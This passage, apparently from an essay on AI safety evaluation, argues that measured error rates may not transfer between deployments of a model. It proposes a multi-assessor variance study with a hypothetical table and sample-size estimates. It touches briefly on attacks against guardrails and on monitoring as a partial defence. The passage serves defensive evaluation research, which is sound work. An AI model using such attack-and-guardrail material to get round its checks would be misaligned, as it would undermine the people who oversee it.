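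The theorem also doesn't estimate how common successful attacks are, or address hallucination or transfer between deployments. It applies equally to the updated checker, so it doesn't show that monitoring solves the problem. Vassilev's advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. This advice is sensible, and the reversed result for ChatGPT-5 supports it better than the proof does.

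### A study that could settle the question

In most of the comparisons above, one team measured the effect of changing one feature of a system. These comparisons show that results can fail to transfer, but not how much of the difference between two published error rates comes from the deployments and how much from the assessors. Separating the two would require several assessors to each test the same several deployments of one model, more than once, under one written protocol.

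Each measured error rate would then be the sum of an overall average and four deviations: one for the deployment, one for the assessor, one for that particular pairing, and one for chance variation between repeats. Researchers can estimate the typical size of each. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 4 points | 69% |
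| Assessor | 2 points | 17% |
| Pairing of the two | 1 point | 4% |
| Repeats | 1.5 points | 10% |

In this case, two assessors who each tested the same deployment once would typically differ by about four percentage points, and one assessor who tested two different deployments would typically find a gap of about six. So a bank would have good reason to run its own test instead of using a result from another deployment. If the first two rows were swapped, the bank would do better to improve the protocol first, because a new test by another assessor could differ from the old one even if the deployments were equally good.

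Medical researchers have already done this kind of analysis. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded information about 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. About 20% of the variation in recorded hormone use came from differences between clinicians, who had understood the question differently and asked it more or less carefully.

The protocol would need to fix the exact wording of the grader's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing the instructions to the same automatic grader moved one model's measured rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 37.5%, a larger gap than many of the differences between deployments. Each deployment should also answer a shared set of questions and a sample of questions from its own users. Results on the shared set would show the effect of the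 deployment's instructions, documents and tools, and comparing results on the two sets would show how much the choice of questions affects them.

The researchers could then test directly whether results carry over. They would leave out one deployment, predict its error rate from the other deployments and its own mix of questions, and compare the prediction with the measured rate. After doing this for every deployment, they could tell a new deployer how far off an estimate based on other deployments is likely to be.

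Eight deployments would be too few to estimate the variation between them precisely. If the estimated standard deviation were four points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 8.1. With 20 deployments, the range would narrow to about 3.0 to 5.8. If four assessors each put 250 questions to all 20 deployments twice, together they would have to grade 40,000 answers. The model would also have to stay the same throughout, so the researchers would probably need an open-weight model they could run themselves.
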